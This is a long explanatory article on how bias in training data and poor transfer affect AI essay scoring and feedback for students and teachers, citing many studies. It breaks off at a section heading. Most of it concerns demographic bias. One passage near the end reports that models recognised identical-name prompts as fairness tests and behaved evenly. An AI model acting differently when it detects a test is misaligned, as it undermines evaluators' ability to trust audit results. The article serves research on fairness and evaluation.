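# Training-data bias and poor transfer in AI feedback for students and teachers

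## How AI feedback is built and why it can fail in a new setting

An AI feedback system is software that scores, comments on or otherwise responds to a learner's or teacher's work. Such systems grade essays and science answers, suggest changes to drafts, respond to children reading aloud, and give teachers feedback on how they talk in class. In 1966 Ellis Page built Project Essay Grade, which predicted the marks humans would give an essay from features a computer could count. For decades afterwards, only testing organisations could afford to build anything similar. Now a teacher can get feedback on a stack of essays by pasting them into a general-purpose chatbot.

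All of these systems depend on data from particular students, tasks and schools. Researchers call a setting with its own students, tasks, language and standards a "domain". They use "transfer" to mean how well a system keeps its accuracy in a domain it was not trained on. Transfer can fail because students in the new school write or speak differently, or because their teacher wants something different from them. A system can also treat one group of students unfairly in every school, including the ones that supplied its data, if the human judgements behind it were unfair. Which of these problems can occur, and where, depends on how the system works.

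### A scorer trained on human ratings

The scorer is the part of a feedback system that gives a piece of work a number or level. In the older design, developers collect student answers to one assignment, have trained people rate them against a rubric (the written criteria), and fit a model that predicts the rating from the text.

Texas uses this design for its state reading and writing tests, which produced 9.7 million written answers in spring 2024, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The contractor, Cambium Assessment, first fitted its scoring engine to answers from earlier test rounds, using measures of spelling, grammar, sentence variety and meaning. For each part of the essay rubric, it fitted one model to the first human rater's scores and another to the second rater's, then combined the two. Once live testing began, people rated a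 random tenth of the answers. Cambium refitted every model on the early part of that sample and rescored everything. People gave the final score for about 28% of answers, including those where a separate model predicted that the engine and a human rater would disagree.

The agency did the refit so that scores would reflect the students' writing and the raters' scoring in that year's test, either of which can change without the other.

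So this design uses two kinds of data, the answers and the human ratings. Many newer scorers also draw on general text, because their developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of it (pre-training) and train it further on rated essays (fine-tuning). *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) cites several comparisons in which fine-tuned scorers still beat large language models that had seen few or no rated examples, provided there were enough rated essays for fine-tuning.

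### A general language model with an instruction and a rubric

The chatbot design needs no rated essays from the class. A developer has already trained the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites, according to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies. A teacher or a software company then gives the model a prompt, the text that tells it what to do, along with the assignment, the rubric and perhaps some sample answers. Human ratings affect the result only through those samples, or when somebody checks the scores afterwards.

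Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, tried this on 822 answers to 166 items from Massachusetts state tests. For each answer, the model received the item, the official rubric, sample answers at different score levels and a fixed set of instructions. Agreement with the official scores varied widely by subject. It was measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 0.951 in mathematics but 0.495 on written expression in English. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.832 in mathematics and 0.778 on written expression.

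The ranking of the models deserves little weight because the models date from 2025, each scored a somewhat different subset of the answers, and several authors work for Colleague AI, a vendor. The gap between subjects is harder to dismiss because GPT-5 had the same kinds of material and the same procedure in both.

A school that adopts this design cannot see much of the data behind it. Delikoura and colleagues point out that training collections of this size are hard to audit, so a teacher has no practical way to learn whether they included writing like her students'. The model can also change while she is using it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models as essay graders, found that an upgrade within one model family moved scores on the same essays by up to 13% of the scale. Two models that tracked human scores equally closely disagreed with each other by as much as 219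 points out of 1,000. The audit proposes a simple check, rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays on a schedule, which caught four of the five shifts.

### A speech or talk classifier

Software that gives feedback on speech works in stages. A speech recogniser first transcribes the recording. For reading practice, the program then compares the transcript with the passage being read and counts mismatches as reading errors. For feedback on teaching, a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) labels each utterance, for example as a question with no fixed answer or as a reply that builds on what a student has just said.

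Developers train the recogniser on transcribed recordings and the classifier on labels from human coders. These two sets of data often come from different people in different places. The recogniser's errors carry into the classifier. If a child reads 100 words correctly but the recogniser gets eight of them wrong, the program reports eight reading errors, and later stages cannot correct them.

Related classifiers infer states such as boredom from the log of a student's clicks and answers in a maths program, rather than from speech. They learn from the logs of students whose states human observers have labelled.

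### Two ways a new setting can differ

Let x stand for a piece of work (an essay, a recording, a log) and y for the judgement it ought to receive. The training data have a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is how often work of kind x turns up, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right judgement for it. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of x and y differs between training and use. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard terms for such shifts to education. A change in P(x) alone is covariate shift, and a change in P(y | x) alone is concept drift. The paper also lists label shift, where P(y) changes but work at each level looks as it did before, as when a stronger class writes more top-level essays.

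Why should a change in P(x) do any harm, if good work is still good work? A scorer that had the right answer for every possible essay would indeed be immune. Real scorers come from minimising an average:

average error = Σ P(x) · error(x)

The sum uses the P(x) of the training set, so a large error on a kind of essay that is rare in that set barely affects it. The model can also rely on regularities that hold only in that set. If longer essays tended to earn higher ratings in training, a model that depends on length will do well on similar essays and badly in a class whose teacher asked for one concise paragraph. Such differences in length are common. *Composable Cross-prompt Essay Scoring by Merging Models* (Lee, Liang and Wu, 2025) uses a public essay collection in which average length ranges from 106 words on one assignment to 725 on another, and treats each assignment as a separate domain.

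A milder version of the same problem occurs when the training data includes few examples from a group. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained scorers for middle-school science answers on data with different numbers of English learners (students whom a school has formally identified as still learning English). They found no bias when the training data included about 30,000 or about 1,000 English learners, but with about 200, they thought there could be reason for concern.

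Concept drift, by contrast, can occur even when the essays stay the same. For example, a teacher who has spent a month on personal narrative might give an essay a 4, while a teacher who asked for a thesis with evidence might give the same essay a 2. Training usually minimises squared error, which, as Uto explains, amounts to estimating the expected rating for a given text. A scorer trained on equal numbers of marks from both teachers would therefore give this essay a 3, and neither teacher would agree. More essays marked in the same way would only make the 3 more certain.

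Telling the model what each teacher wants would help. If x includes the rubric as well as the essay, the two teachers are giving the model different inputs, and the right judgement can differ between them without contradiction. This is much of the appeal of giving a language model a rubric, but it works only as far as the rubric states what the teacher cares about and the model applies it. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) therefore tests new rubrics both on their own and together with new essays, whereas most earlier research varied the assignment.

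The division into covariate shift and concept shift does not cover every case. A new assignment can produce essays unlike any in the training set, and for such an essay x, the training data contain no P(y | x) to compare with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails in this case and proposes a substitute that can be estimated from samples.

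In practice the factors tend to change together, which makes them hard to separate afterwards. Lee, Frenk and colleagues used five school years of data, from 2019–20 to 2023–24, from an online learning platform. They trained models to predict whether a student would get the next question right, then tested each model on later years. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. All the models got worse over time. AUC fell by roughly 0.03 for a simple model with about 2,000 adjustable numbers and by roughly 0.17 for a neural network with 12.4 million. The researchers interpret this as vulnerability to concept drift, which may well be right, but the share of correct answers on the platform also fell from 72.8% to 66.0% over those years, so the mix of students or questions was probably changing too.

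### Bias that is already in the ratings

Nothing above requires the human ratings to be wrong. Suppose now that they are, and in a patterned way. One can write the rating of an essay as

rating = quality + b + random error

where b is zero for most students and minus half a point for one group, perhaps because raters react to features of dialect that the rubric does not mention. The random error averages out over many raters. The b does not, if the raters share it.

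A model trained on these ratings will also learn the penalty, even without data on who wrote each essay, as long as the text contains the features that trigger it. This can happen without any distribution shift. The scorer could move to a new school with identical students and raters, agree with those raters as well as anyone could, and still mark the group down. Refitting on fresh ratings, as Texas does, would correct for a change in how students write but leave b unchanged.

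Ordinary accuracy checks cannot detect a bias that all the human raters share, because they use those raters' scores as the standard. The "true score" of testing theory has the same problem. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, define it as the expected value of human ratings for a response, so it includes any shared bias. Detecting that bias requires outside evidence, such as scores from raters with different training or a separate measure of the same skill. Many data sets also cannot show how much raters differ. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) acknowledges that with a single human score per essay, it is hard to tell a model's error from legitimate disagreement.

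### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays on which machine and human give the same score. It treats a miss by one point and a miss by four alike, which is why researchers prefer QWK:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays that got score i from the human and j from the machine. Eᵢⱼ is the share we would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated but each kept its own distribution. N is the number of score levels. Because the difference between the two scores is squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

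QWK mixes scatter with consistent harshness or leniency. The standardised mean difference (SMD) isolates the latter:

SMD = (mean machine score − mean human score) / standard deviation of the scores

Texas uses the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of scores. Casabianca and colleagues report that, by convention, a scorer is acceptable if its QWK is at least 0.70 and its SMD is between -0.15 and 0.15.

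Human raters' errors can also keep a machine's QWK below 1. Uto simulated two noisy raters on a scale from 0 to 10. When the raters' random error had a standard deviation of two points, a perfect scorer reached a QWK of only 0.89 against their average, and the two raters reached 0.68 with each other.

Suppose a scorer rates 1,000 essays on a scale from 1 to 6 and gets 900 exactly right. The other 100 come from a small group of students, and it scores each of these essays a point too low. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the human ratings have the same distribution in both groups, with 5% of essays at 2, 30% each at 3, 4 and 5, and 5% at 6. The standard deviation is then exactly one point.

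| | Essays | Exact agreement | QWK | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 1,000 | 90% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| Majority | 900 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small group | 100 | 0% | 0.67 | −1.00 |

The scorer passes both conventional limits on the full sample even though it gives every essay in the small group the wrong score. Even the group's own QWK only just misses 0.70, because the scorer puts the group's essays in the correct order, which raises QWK considerably. The SMD shows the problem clearly, but only when calculated for the group separately. In this example, the full-sample SMD is roughly the group's share of the students, so a one-point penalty would stay within the limit until the group made up about 15% of them.

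The group offset is the gap between machine and human scores for this group minus the same gap for everyone else, here one full point. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) likewise treats the SMD within a subgroup as a measure of bias, if the subgroup is well enough represented. The SMD has its own weakness, since it is zero when a scorer is a point high on half of a group's essays and a point low on the rest. QWK is also least dependable for small groups. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) found cases where it became unstable or misleading as data sets shrank, scores clustered at a few levels, or the score range changed.

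### Population validity

A model that performs well on average can still fail for one group of students. Education researchers have used the term "population validity" since at least 2014 for the ability to generalise across all subgroups. In *Population validity for educational data mining models*, Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014) studied detectors of four emotional states that matter for learning. Their data came from urban, suburban and rural students in the north-eastern United States who used ASSISTments, a maths program for middle schools. Detectors trained mainly on one of these populations did not carry over to the others, even though all three lived in the same region. Training on all three helped, but the result still fell short of population validity. The models carried over better between urban and suburban students than to rural ones.

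Later work was more encouraging. Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) trained emotion detectors on a year of data from 69,174 students on an online maths platform, and models trained on one group performed about as well on the others. Separate models for each group had only a small advantage over a single model for everyone. This does not show that the rural problem had gone away, because Jensen and colleagues grouped students by their typical use of the platform and demographic features, whereas Ocumpaugh and colleagues had compared urban, suburban and rural populations.

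## Writing comments that change with the student's label

A language model can respond differently to two students who hand in identical work if its instructions describe them differently. The emotion detectors described above were used on different students in different places, but here only the description needs to change. Vendors advertise personalisation as a benefit of feedback tools, and a tool connected to a school's records could pass on a student's language status or past grades without the teacher typing anything. In the notation used earlier, the description becomes part of x, along with the essay and the rubric. The rubric should change the comments, but a student's race probably should not, and people disagree about whether a learning disability or English-learner status should.

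### One added sentence

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) measured how such descriptions affect comments on writing. They used 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders from PERSUADE, a public collection of student writing. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. Four language models commented on every essay: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

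In the basic instruction, the researchers asked the model to act as a middle-school English teacher and write comments on particular excerpts that would "best address the student's needs". For the other runs, they added one sentence, such as "The student has an English language learner designation" or "The student is Black / African American", and changed nothing else. They compared the feedback for Black, Hispanic and Asian students with the feedback for white students, female students with male students, unmotivated students with motivated ones, and students below academic standards with those above them. English learners and students with a learning disability had no opposite label, so the researchers compared their feedback with the feedback written without a label.

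To find out what had changed, the researchers pooled all the comments written under each label and looked for words that were unusually common in one pool. If a word makes up a share p of pool A and a share q of pool B, then

log-odds ratio = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

A positive log-odds ratio means the word is more typical of A. Dividing the ratio by its standard error gives a z-score, which shows whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. Suppose "spelling" appears 300 times in 100,000 words of feedback for English learners and 200 times in 100,000 words of other feedback. The log-odds ratio is about 0.41 and z is about 4.5. If the counts were three and two in 1,000 words each, the ratio would be the same but z would be only 0.4, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers also adjusted the counts using each word's frequency in the two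 pools combined, which keeps rare words from getting extreme scores.

They ran this test separately for each model, and a word passed if its z-score was beyond 1.96 and it appeared at least 30 times. They took the words that passed with more than one model, removed those about the essay topic, merged near-synonyms and kept the top 20 as the label's word set. Their second measure, concentration, is the percentage of words in a piece of feedback that belong to the set, leaving out very common words and topic words. They then used a regression to estimate how much each label raised the concentration, holding constant the essay's score, its author's real characteristics, the assignment and the model.

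### Results by label

| Label | Some words in its set | Concentration with no label | Change with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below academic standards | should, spelling, error, unclear | 10.6% | +2.4 points |
| English learner | verb, tense, vocabulary, mistake | 4.9% | +3.8 points |
| Learning disability | let's, easier, shorter, simpler | 3.3% | +3.3 points |
| Black | powerful, systemic, our, excellent | 1.0% | +1.9 points |
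| Hispanic | family, English, cultural, formal | 1.7% | +2.0 points |
| Asian | respect, academic, polished, education | 2.4% | +1.4 points |
| Female | love, empathy, wonderful, we | 6.1% | +0.6 points |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting, love | 5.8% | +4.3 points |

Each row counts a different set of words, so the rows do not rank the labels by importance. For an English learner, language-correction words rose from about five in every 100 counted words to nearly nine. The rise for Black students is smaller in percentage points, but the share nearly tripled from about 1%. Even the sentence "The student is White" raised the share of words from the "Black" set by 0.35 percentage points, so naming any race seems to bring in some talk of identity.

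Describing a student as above academic standards cut the low-achievement words by 4.3 points, more than describing a student as below standards raised them. Feedback written with no information about the student is therefore closer to the feedback for a weak student than to the feedback for a strong one.

With the English-learner label, GPT-4o wrote, "Remember to capitalize 'I' when you use it to refer to yourself." With no label, it wrote, "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim." Tan and colleagues picked their examples from comments containing top-ranked words, so this pair shows the contrast at its strongest. But the word counts show the same pattern, with "evidence", "argument", "claim" and "reasoning" all appearing less often for English learners. This suggests that corrections displaced comments on the student's argument.

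Psychologists had already described two habits in human teachers. In positive feedback bias, teachers overpraise minority students. In feedback withholding, they avoid substantive criticism of those students' work for fear of appearing racist. Tan and colleagues see both patterns in the models. Feedback for Black students used "great" and "excellent" more often than feedback for white students, and "unclear", "evidence" and "claim" less often. It also used "grammar" and "spelling" less often, so a Black student would get fewer minor corrections as well as less substantive help. The researchers infer the withholding from word frequencies and did not count how many criticisms each essay received.

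The researchers also did not test what causes the pattern. Tan told The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". That is plausible, since the models learned from human writing, but later training meant to make them polite and inoffensive might produce the same pattern.

A similar lift appears in ratings of students. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) compared students described by group with a control described only as "a student". It found that nearly every group received higher ratings than the control when the description was negative but vague, with no grades or other figures. With minimal information, however, low-income students were rated as much as 0.59 below the control in graduation planning, while African American girls were rated 0.37 above it in college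 counselling.

### How much of the increase is built in

The problem with the concentration figures is that Tan and colleagues chose each word set because its words were common in the labelled feedback, and then measured how common they were in that same feedback. Even if a label had no effect, some words would be more common by chance, and counting them again would show an increase. The problem is most direct for English learners and students with learning disabilities, where the regression compares the same two pools of text that the words were chosen from.

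Luck alone probably did not fill the lists, though. If a label had no effect, a given word would pass the test in the label's direction about 2.5% of the time with one model, and about 0.4% of the time with at least two of the four. That is roughly four words for every 1,000 tested, and the researchers found about 20 for every label. The real number of lucky words would be higher than four, because the test treats words as independent, while a reply that mentions spelling once tends to mention it again. But luck would not explain why "verb", "tense", "plural" and "apostrophe" all appear for the same label. So the direction of the English-learner result seems right, but 3.8 points is probably somewhat too high. The researchers could have estimated the excess by choosing the words from half of the essays and measuring them in the other half.

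The results for race and gender are less reliable. When the researchers repeated the word search for each assignment separately, the top words overlapped by 63–72% for achievement, language, disability and motivation, but by only 24–38% for race and gender, although some of the unmatched words were near-synonyms.

One smaller experiment avoids the circularity. The researchers replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, then counted how often words from the existing sets appeared in the new feedback. Feedback for Black names still used more words from the "Black" set, and feedback for names that were not white or not male used slightly more words from the sets for learning disability and low motivation. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of the labels, and often noisy. They are the more relevant results for a teacher who enters only a student's first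 name.

The instruction also matters because the model was told to address the student's needs and then given one fact about the student, which is close to a request to use that fact. The effect might be weaker in a tool that mentioned race somewhere in a long student record. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. No students read the comments, so the study cannot show whether anyone would have learned less from them.

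### When adapting to the student makes sense

Tan and colleagues think some adaptation to who a student is may be better than treating everyone alike, provided the approach is explicit and somebody is accountable for it. They cite a survey suggesting that teachers want AI tools to respond to students' identities. The Hechinger Report similarly says many educators believe culturally responsive teaching makes students more engaged. It also quotes Tanya Baker of the National Writing Project, who worries that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn".

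Tan's (2026) plainer account of the research, *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, compares the models with a teacher who knows the class. Such a teacher might reasonably start with encouragement for one student and focus on grammar for another, based on what she knows of each. The models instead change their comments in the same way for every student who shares a label.

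The value of a label depends largely on whether it adds anything to what the essay already shows. A model can comment on an English learner's verb tense errors without knowing the writer's status, because the errors are in the essay. If the tenses are fine, the essay is a better guide than the label. But an essay doesn't show how its writer takes criticism or whether she will understand the word "counterargument". A label might help a model judge these things, though a sentence from her teacher would help more.

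*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) audited science and maths explanations for Indian and American students. The four models it tested gave simpler explanations to students from marginalised backgrounds, with the largest effects for income, disability and the language the student was taught in. The paper concludes that systems should respond to knowledge the student has demonstrated. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) also found the most bias for income and disability, and the least for gender and race. A simpler explanation can help a student who needs it, but these models were given only a description of the student.

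Good teachers also adapt their comments to things other than a student's identity, such as the stage of the draft and the student's ability. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, studied comments from three university writing courses. They sorted the comments into seven types, such as mistakes, elaboration and the requirements of the task, and checked whether the mix changed between drafts and between stronger and weaker students. None of the six models they tested adapted as the expert teacher did, even though the prompt included the rubric, the whole essay, the draft stage and any earlier feedback. When one student wrote a paragraph about things she and her twin both loved, the teacher asked how the details served one central idea and who the essay was for, while Google's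 Gemini pointed out that several sentences began with "I love".

### Gender in the essay and in the instruction

A cue about gender can come from the essay itself as well as from the instruction. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested both on six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They selected 600 student essays that contained gendered words. Using a list of 192 word pairs such as he/she, they replaced male words with female ones in 300 essays and female words with male ones in the other 300. In a separate experiment, they left the essays unchanged and varied the instruction, presenting the author as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school.

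The researchers converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers, instead of counting words. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The distance between two replies is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their embeddings. The researchers shuffled the replies between groups 5,000 times to see what distances chance would give.

Replacing male words with female ones shifted the feedback more than chance would with all six models. The effects were small, with Cohen's d (the difference measured in standard deviations) between 0.26 and 0.29. Replacing female words with male ones had no significant effect on this measure with any model. Ordinary variation between runs does not seem to explain the male-to-female shift. When the researchers submitted 300 unchanged essays a second time, the average distance was within 0.0003 of the shuffled average,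 while the distance after the male-to-female swap exceeded the shuffled average by 0.0075 to 0.0107.

The stated author had no detectable effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or on two versions of DeepSeek-R1. For the other three models, the difference between John and Emily was small with GPT-5 mini (d = 0.20), medium with GPT-4o mini (d = 0.62) and large with Llama 3 8B (d = 1.19).

These embedding distances reflect any change in meaning, including changes that would not matter to a student. A reply that mentions "Cowgirls" because the altered essay does, or that greets Emily by name, will be some distance from its counterpart even if the advice is identical. Du and colleagues interpret the one-sided result as a sign that models treat male as the default, but the essays could also explain it, since the two directions used different ones. The instruction also changed the student's school, not only the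 name and pronoun.

The wording of the advice differed less than the larger distances suggest. In samples of GPT-4o mini's feedback, first-person pronouns appeared 0.16 times per 100 words for Emily and 0.08 times for John, which fits the warmer, more personal tone that Tan and colleagues found for girls. The researchers also measured phrases that leave the choice to the student, such as "you could explore", and found rates of 28 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. If the feedback gave girls in particular less autonomy, one would expect Alex's rate to be higher than Emily's, but it was lower.

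### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

Teachers also use AI to decide how to respond to a student's behaviour, and a biased suggestion there could do more damage than a bland comment on an essay. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that assesses technology for families and schools, rated AI assistants for teachers a moderate risk overall and singled out behaviour plans as a concern.

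Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* describes a test of MagicSchool's tool for suggesting behaviour interventions and a similar one from Google. Researchers submitted the same account of an aggressive student who struggled with reading 50 times with white-coded names and 50 times with Black-coded names, split evenly between male and female names. Google's Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to Annie's aggression and "immediate" responses to Lakeesha's. For Kareem, it advised clear expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, but did not mention positive reinforcement.

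Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said that the individual plans for Black-coded names had looked "pretty good" (Prothero, 2025, *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*). He saw the differences only when he compared the whole sample with the plans for white-coded names. A teacher who asks for one plan has nothing to compare it with, so would have no reason to correct it.

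Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the findings. Google still switched off the shortcut that offered teachers a behaviour plan while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it already tells users to leave out students' names.

It is hard to judge who is right. Chalkbeat calls the plans for Black-coded names more punitive, but none of the extracts it quotes recommends a punishment. Common Sense Media's assessment page, *AI Teacher Assistants*, gives no count of how many plans had each feature. With 50 plans in each group, chance would be a plausible explanation for a gap of less than around 20 percentage points in a feature found in about half the plans. The companies' reply is no easier to check, since neither news report includes figures from the companies' own tests. Both tools can also give a different answer each time, and the model behind a product can change between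 tests.

Such comparisons can be uncertain even when the gaps look large. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) includes a test of a related tool, Khanmigo's assistant for writing individualized education programs, the plans that American schools draw up for students with disabilities. In plans generated in July 2024, regular behaviour check-ins appeared for 40% of Black students, 39% of Hispanic students and 29% of white students. Staff training appeared for 68%, 57% and 86% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

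Common Sense Media recommends against using AI for behaviour plans at all, however the question of race is settled, because a good plan draws on information from many sources over a long period, and these tools work from a short description.

### Newer models

The closest tests of newer models leave out either the student's label or the feedback on writing. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) gave student essays to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, without describing the writers. They compared the models' comments with 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. Requests for mechanical fixes, which need no judgement or new reasoning from the student, made up 73% of the models' comments and 48% of the teachers'. Newer models therefore still tend to focus on corrections, as older ones did, and an English-learner label that strengthened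 this tendency would add to an already high share of corrections.

The closest evidence on student labels comes from tutoring. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) had five AI tutors, including GPT-5 mini, teach maths, physics and chemistry to a simulated student. The simulated student's instructions stayed the same, while the tutor's instructions described the student as a boy or a girl, an immigrant or a native, and so on. Another model judged the tutoring, for instance on whether the tutor broke the problem into steps or gave the answer away.

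The researchers measured each gap on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means neither description tends to get better tutoring, and treated anything beyond 0.10 in either direction as meaningful. First language and immigration produced the largest gaps. In physics, GPT-5 mini's average gap for first language was 0.21. Because these averages ignore which group did better, random variation raises them, and they do not show that English learners got worse teaching. Gender produced smaller gaps, which suggests that language status deserves more attention.

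GPT-5 mini responded less to names than to stated labels, as the models in the essay study had. Llama 3.1 8B, which was in both studies, responded more to names than to labels this time. It barely responded to labels, but its gap in physics reached 0.21 when the names differed in both gender and ethnicity.

Outside education, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and medical triage cases that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found much more bias when models rated the character of people in a text. 18 of 19 models gave higher ratings for aggression when the text used Black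 names. For hiring, the models favoured minority names. Comments on an essay involve impressions of the writer as well as a judgment of the work, so the lack of significant differences in loan decisions is weak evidence that such comments are unbiased.

Another finding by Vohra and Ravikiran complicates any repeat of the essay study. When they presented four identical applications under names from four racial groups, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked the purpose of the request afterwards, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They did so in only 2% of cases when the applications varied in quality, as real ones do. A prompt containing only an essay and the sentence "The student is Black" may also look like a test. A fairer trial of current models would include the label in an ordinary student record, alongside grades, attendance and reading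 level, as a school's software would.

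## Essay scores across racial and language groups in US schools

An essay scorer can treat groups of students differently without any information about who they are. The models that Tan and colleagues tested changed their comments because an instruction named the student's race or language status. But even when a scorer is given only the essay, the assignment and the rubric, groups of students write differently on average, and the scorer may give those differences more or less weight than a human rater would.

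### GPT-4o and human raters on 13,121 essays

In 2024, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays that trained raters had already scored. The essays came from PERSUADE, the collection that Tan and colleagues also used. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) describe PERSUADE as 25,488 persuasive essays on 15 assignments by students in grades 6 to 12. For most assignments, the collection records the students' gender, race, English-learner status, economic disadvantage and disability. Two people scored every essay from 1 to 6, and their agreement was 0.745 as measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), but the public version includes only the final score.

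Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o the raters' scoring guide but no rated examples. Neither the raters nor the model was given the students' race. According to The Hechinger Report, which saw a draft of the results, GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8 and the raters' averaged 3.7. For Asian American students, GPT-4o's scores averaged 3.2 and the raters' averaged 4.3. Johnson and Zhang also published a journal article on scoring without rated examples, *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (2024).

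Most of the difference arises because GPT-4o graded more harshly than the raters in general. It scored white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the raters did. It scored Asian American students 1.1 points lower, so their group offset, the gap beyond this general harshness, was −0.2. (The Hechinger Report puts it at a quarter of a point.) A school could correct the overall average by adding 0.9 to every score, but Asian American students would still be about 0.2 points short.

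GPT-4o could have produced this offset without reacting to anything particular to Asian American students' writing. It gave only three essays a 6, while the raters gave 732, and it gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that the raters had scored as 5. A scorer that compresses the scale in this way takes most from the students with the best essays, and Asian American students had the highest human scores of any group. Suppose a group's machine average rises by s points for each point on the human scale:

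machine mean = 2.8 + s × (human mean − 3.7)

With s = 0.67, the formula predicts a mean of 3.2 for a group with a human mean of 4.3, which matches the result for Asian American students. It also predicts a smaller shortfall for groups with lower human scores. In PERSUADE as a whole, Black and Hispanic students averaged about 0.3 points below white students, so their shortfall should have been about 0.1 points smaller than white students', but it was not. Compression might explain the Asian American offset while hiding a small offset against Black and Hispanic students. The figures are rounded to a tenth of a point, which is too coarse to settle this.

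Length is another possible cause. Asian students wrote the longest essays in PERSUADE, averaging 504 words, compared with 427 for white students and just under 400 for Black and Hispanic students. On a similar collection, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* found that length had a correlation of 0.71 with human scores but only 0.47 with Llama 3.1 70B's scores. If GPT-4o also gave less credit for length than the raters did, its scores would fall furthest below theirs for the students who wrote the longest essays.

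Automated scorers trained on human ratings can learn how much the raters reward length, and several have erred by scoring some students too high. The Hechinger Report describes one from a 2021 competition, built on the language model BERT, that gave Asian American students higher marks on a reading test than human raters did.

### GPT-4o with sample essays

The Hechinger Report suggested that a few sample essays might reduce the offset. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave GPT-4o such samples, but they used different essays, from ASAP 2.0. Their organisation, the Learning Agency, helped to build this collection of about 24,000 argumentative essays by American middle and high school students. The students wrote about texts they had just read, and some assignments, such as one on exploring Venus, also appear in PERSUADE.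 The test used about 5,200 essays that the Learning Agency had kept unpublished, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen them in training. For each score, the instructions to GPT-4o included a sample essay and the percentage of essays that had received that score.

Burleigh and colleagues describe the demographic bias as minimal. GPT-4o's average for each group was fairly close to the raters' average, so the bias was much less severe than in the ETS test. Their main criticism is that GPT-4o's scores bunched in the middle, with more 3s and 4s than the raters gave and no 6s. The missing 6s matter less than in the ETS test because raters gave a 6 to only 0.61% of the ASAP 2.0 essays (about 30 of 5,200), compared with 5.6% in the ETS test. GPT-4o's instruction also stated how rare 6s were.

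Whether a difference is "minimal" also depends on the threshold. Burleigh and colleagues counted a difference as practically important only if it reached half a standard deviation. The offset in the ETS test was about 0.2 standard deviations, so it would not have counted. *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter limit of 0.1 for the gap between standardised human and machine scores in any group.

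### Score gaps and scorer bias

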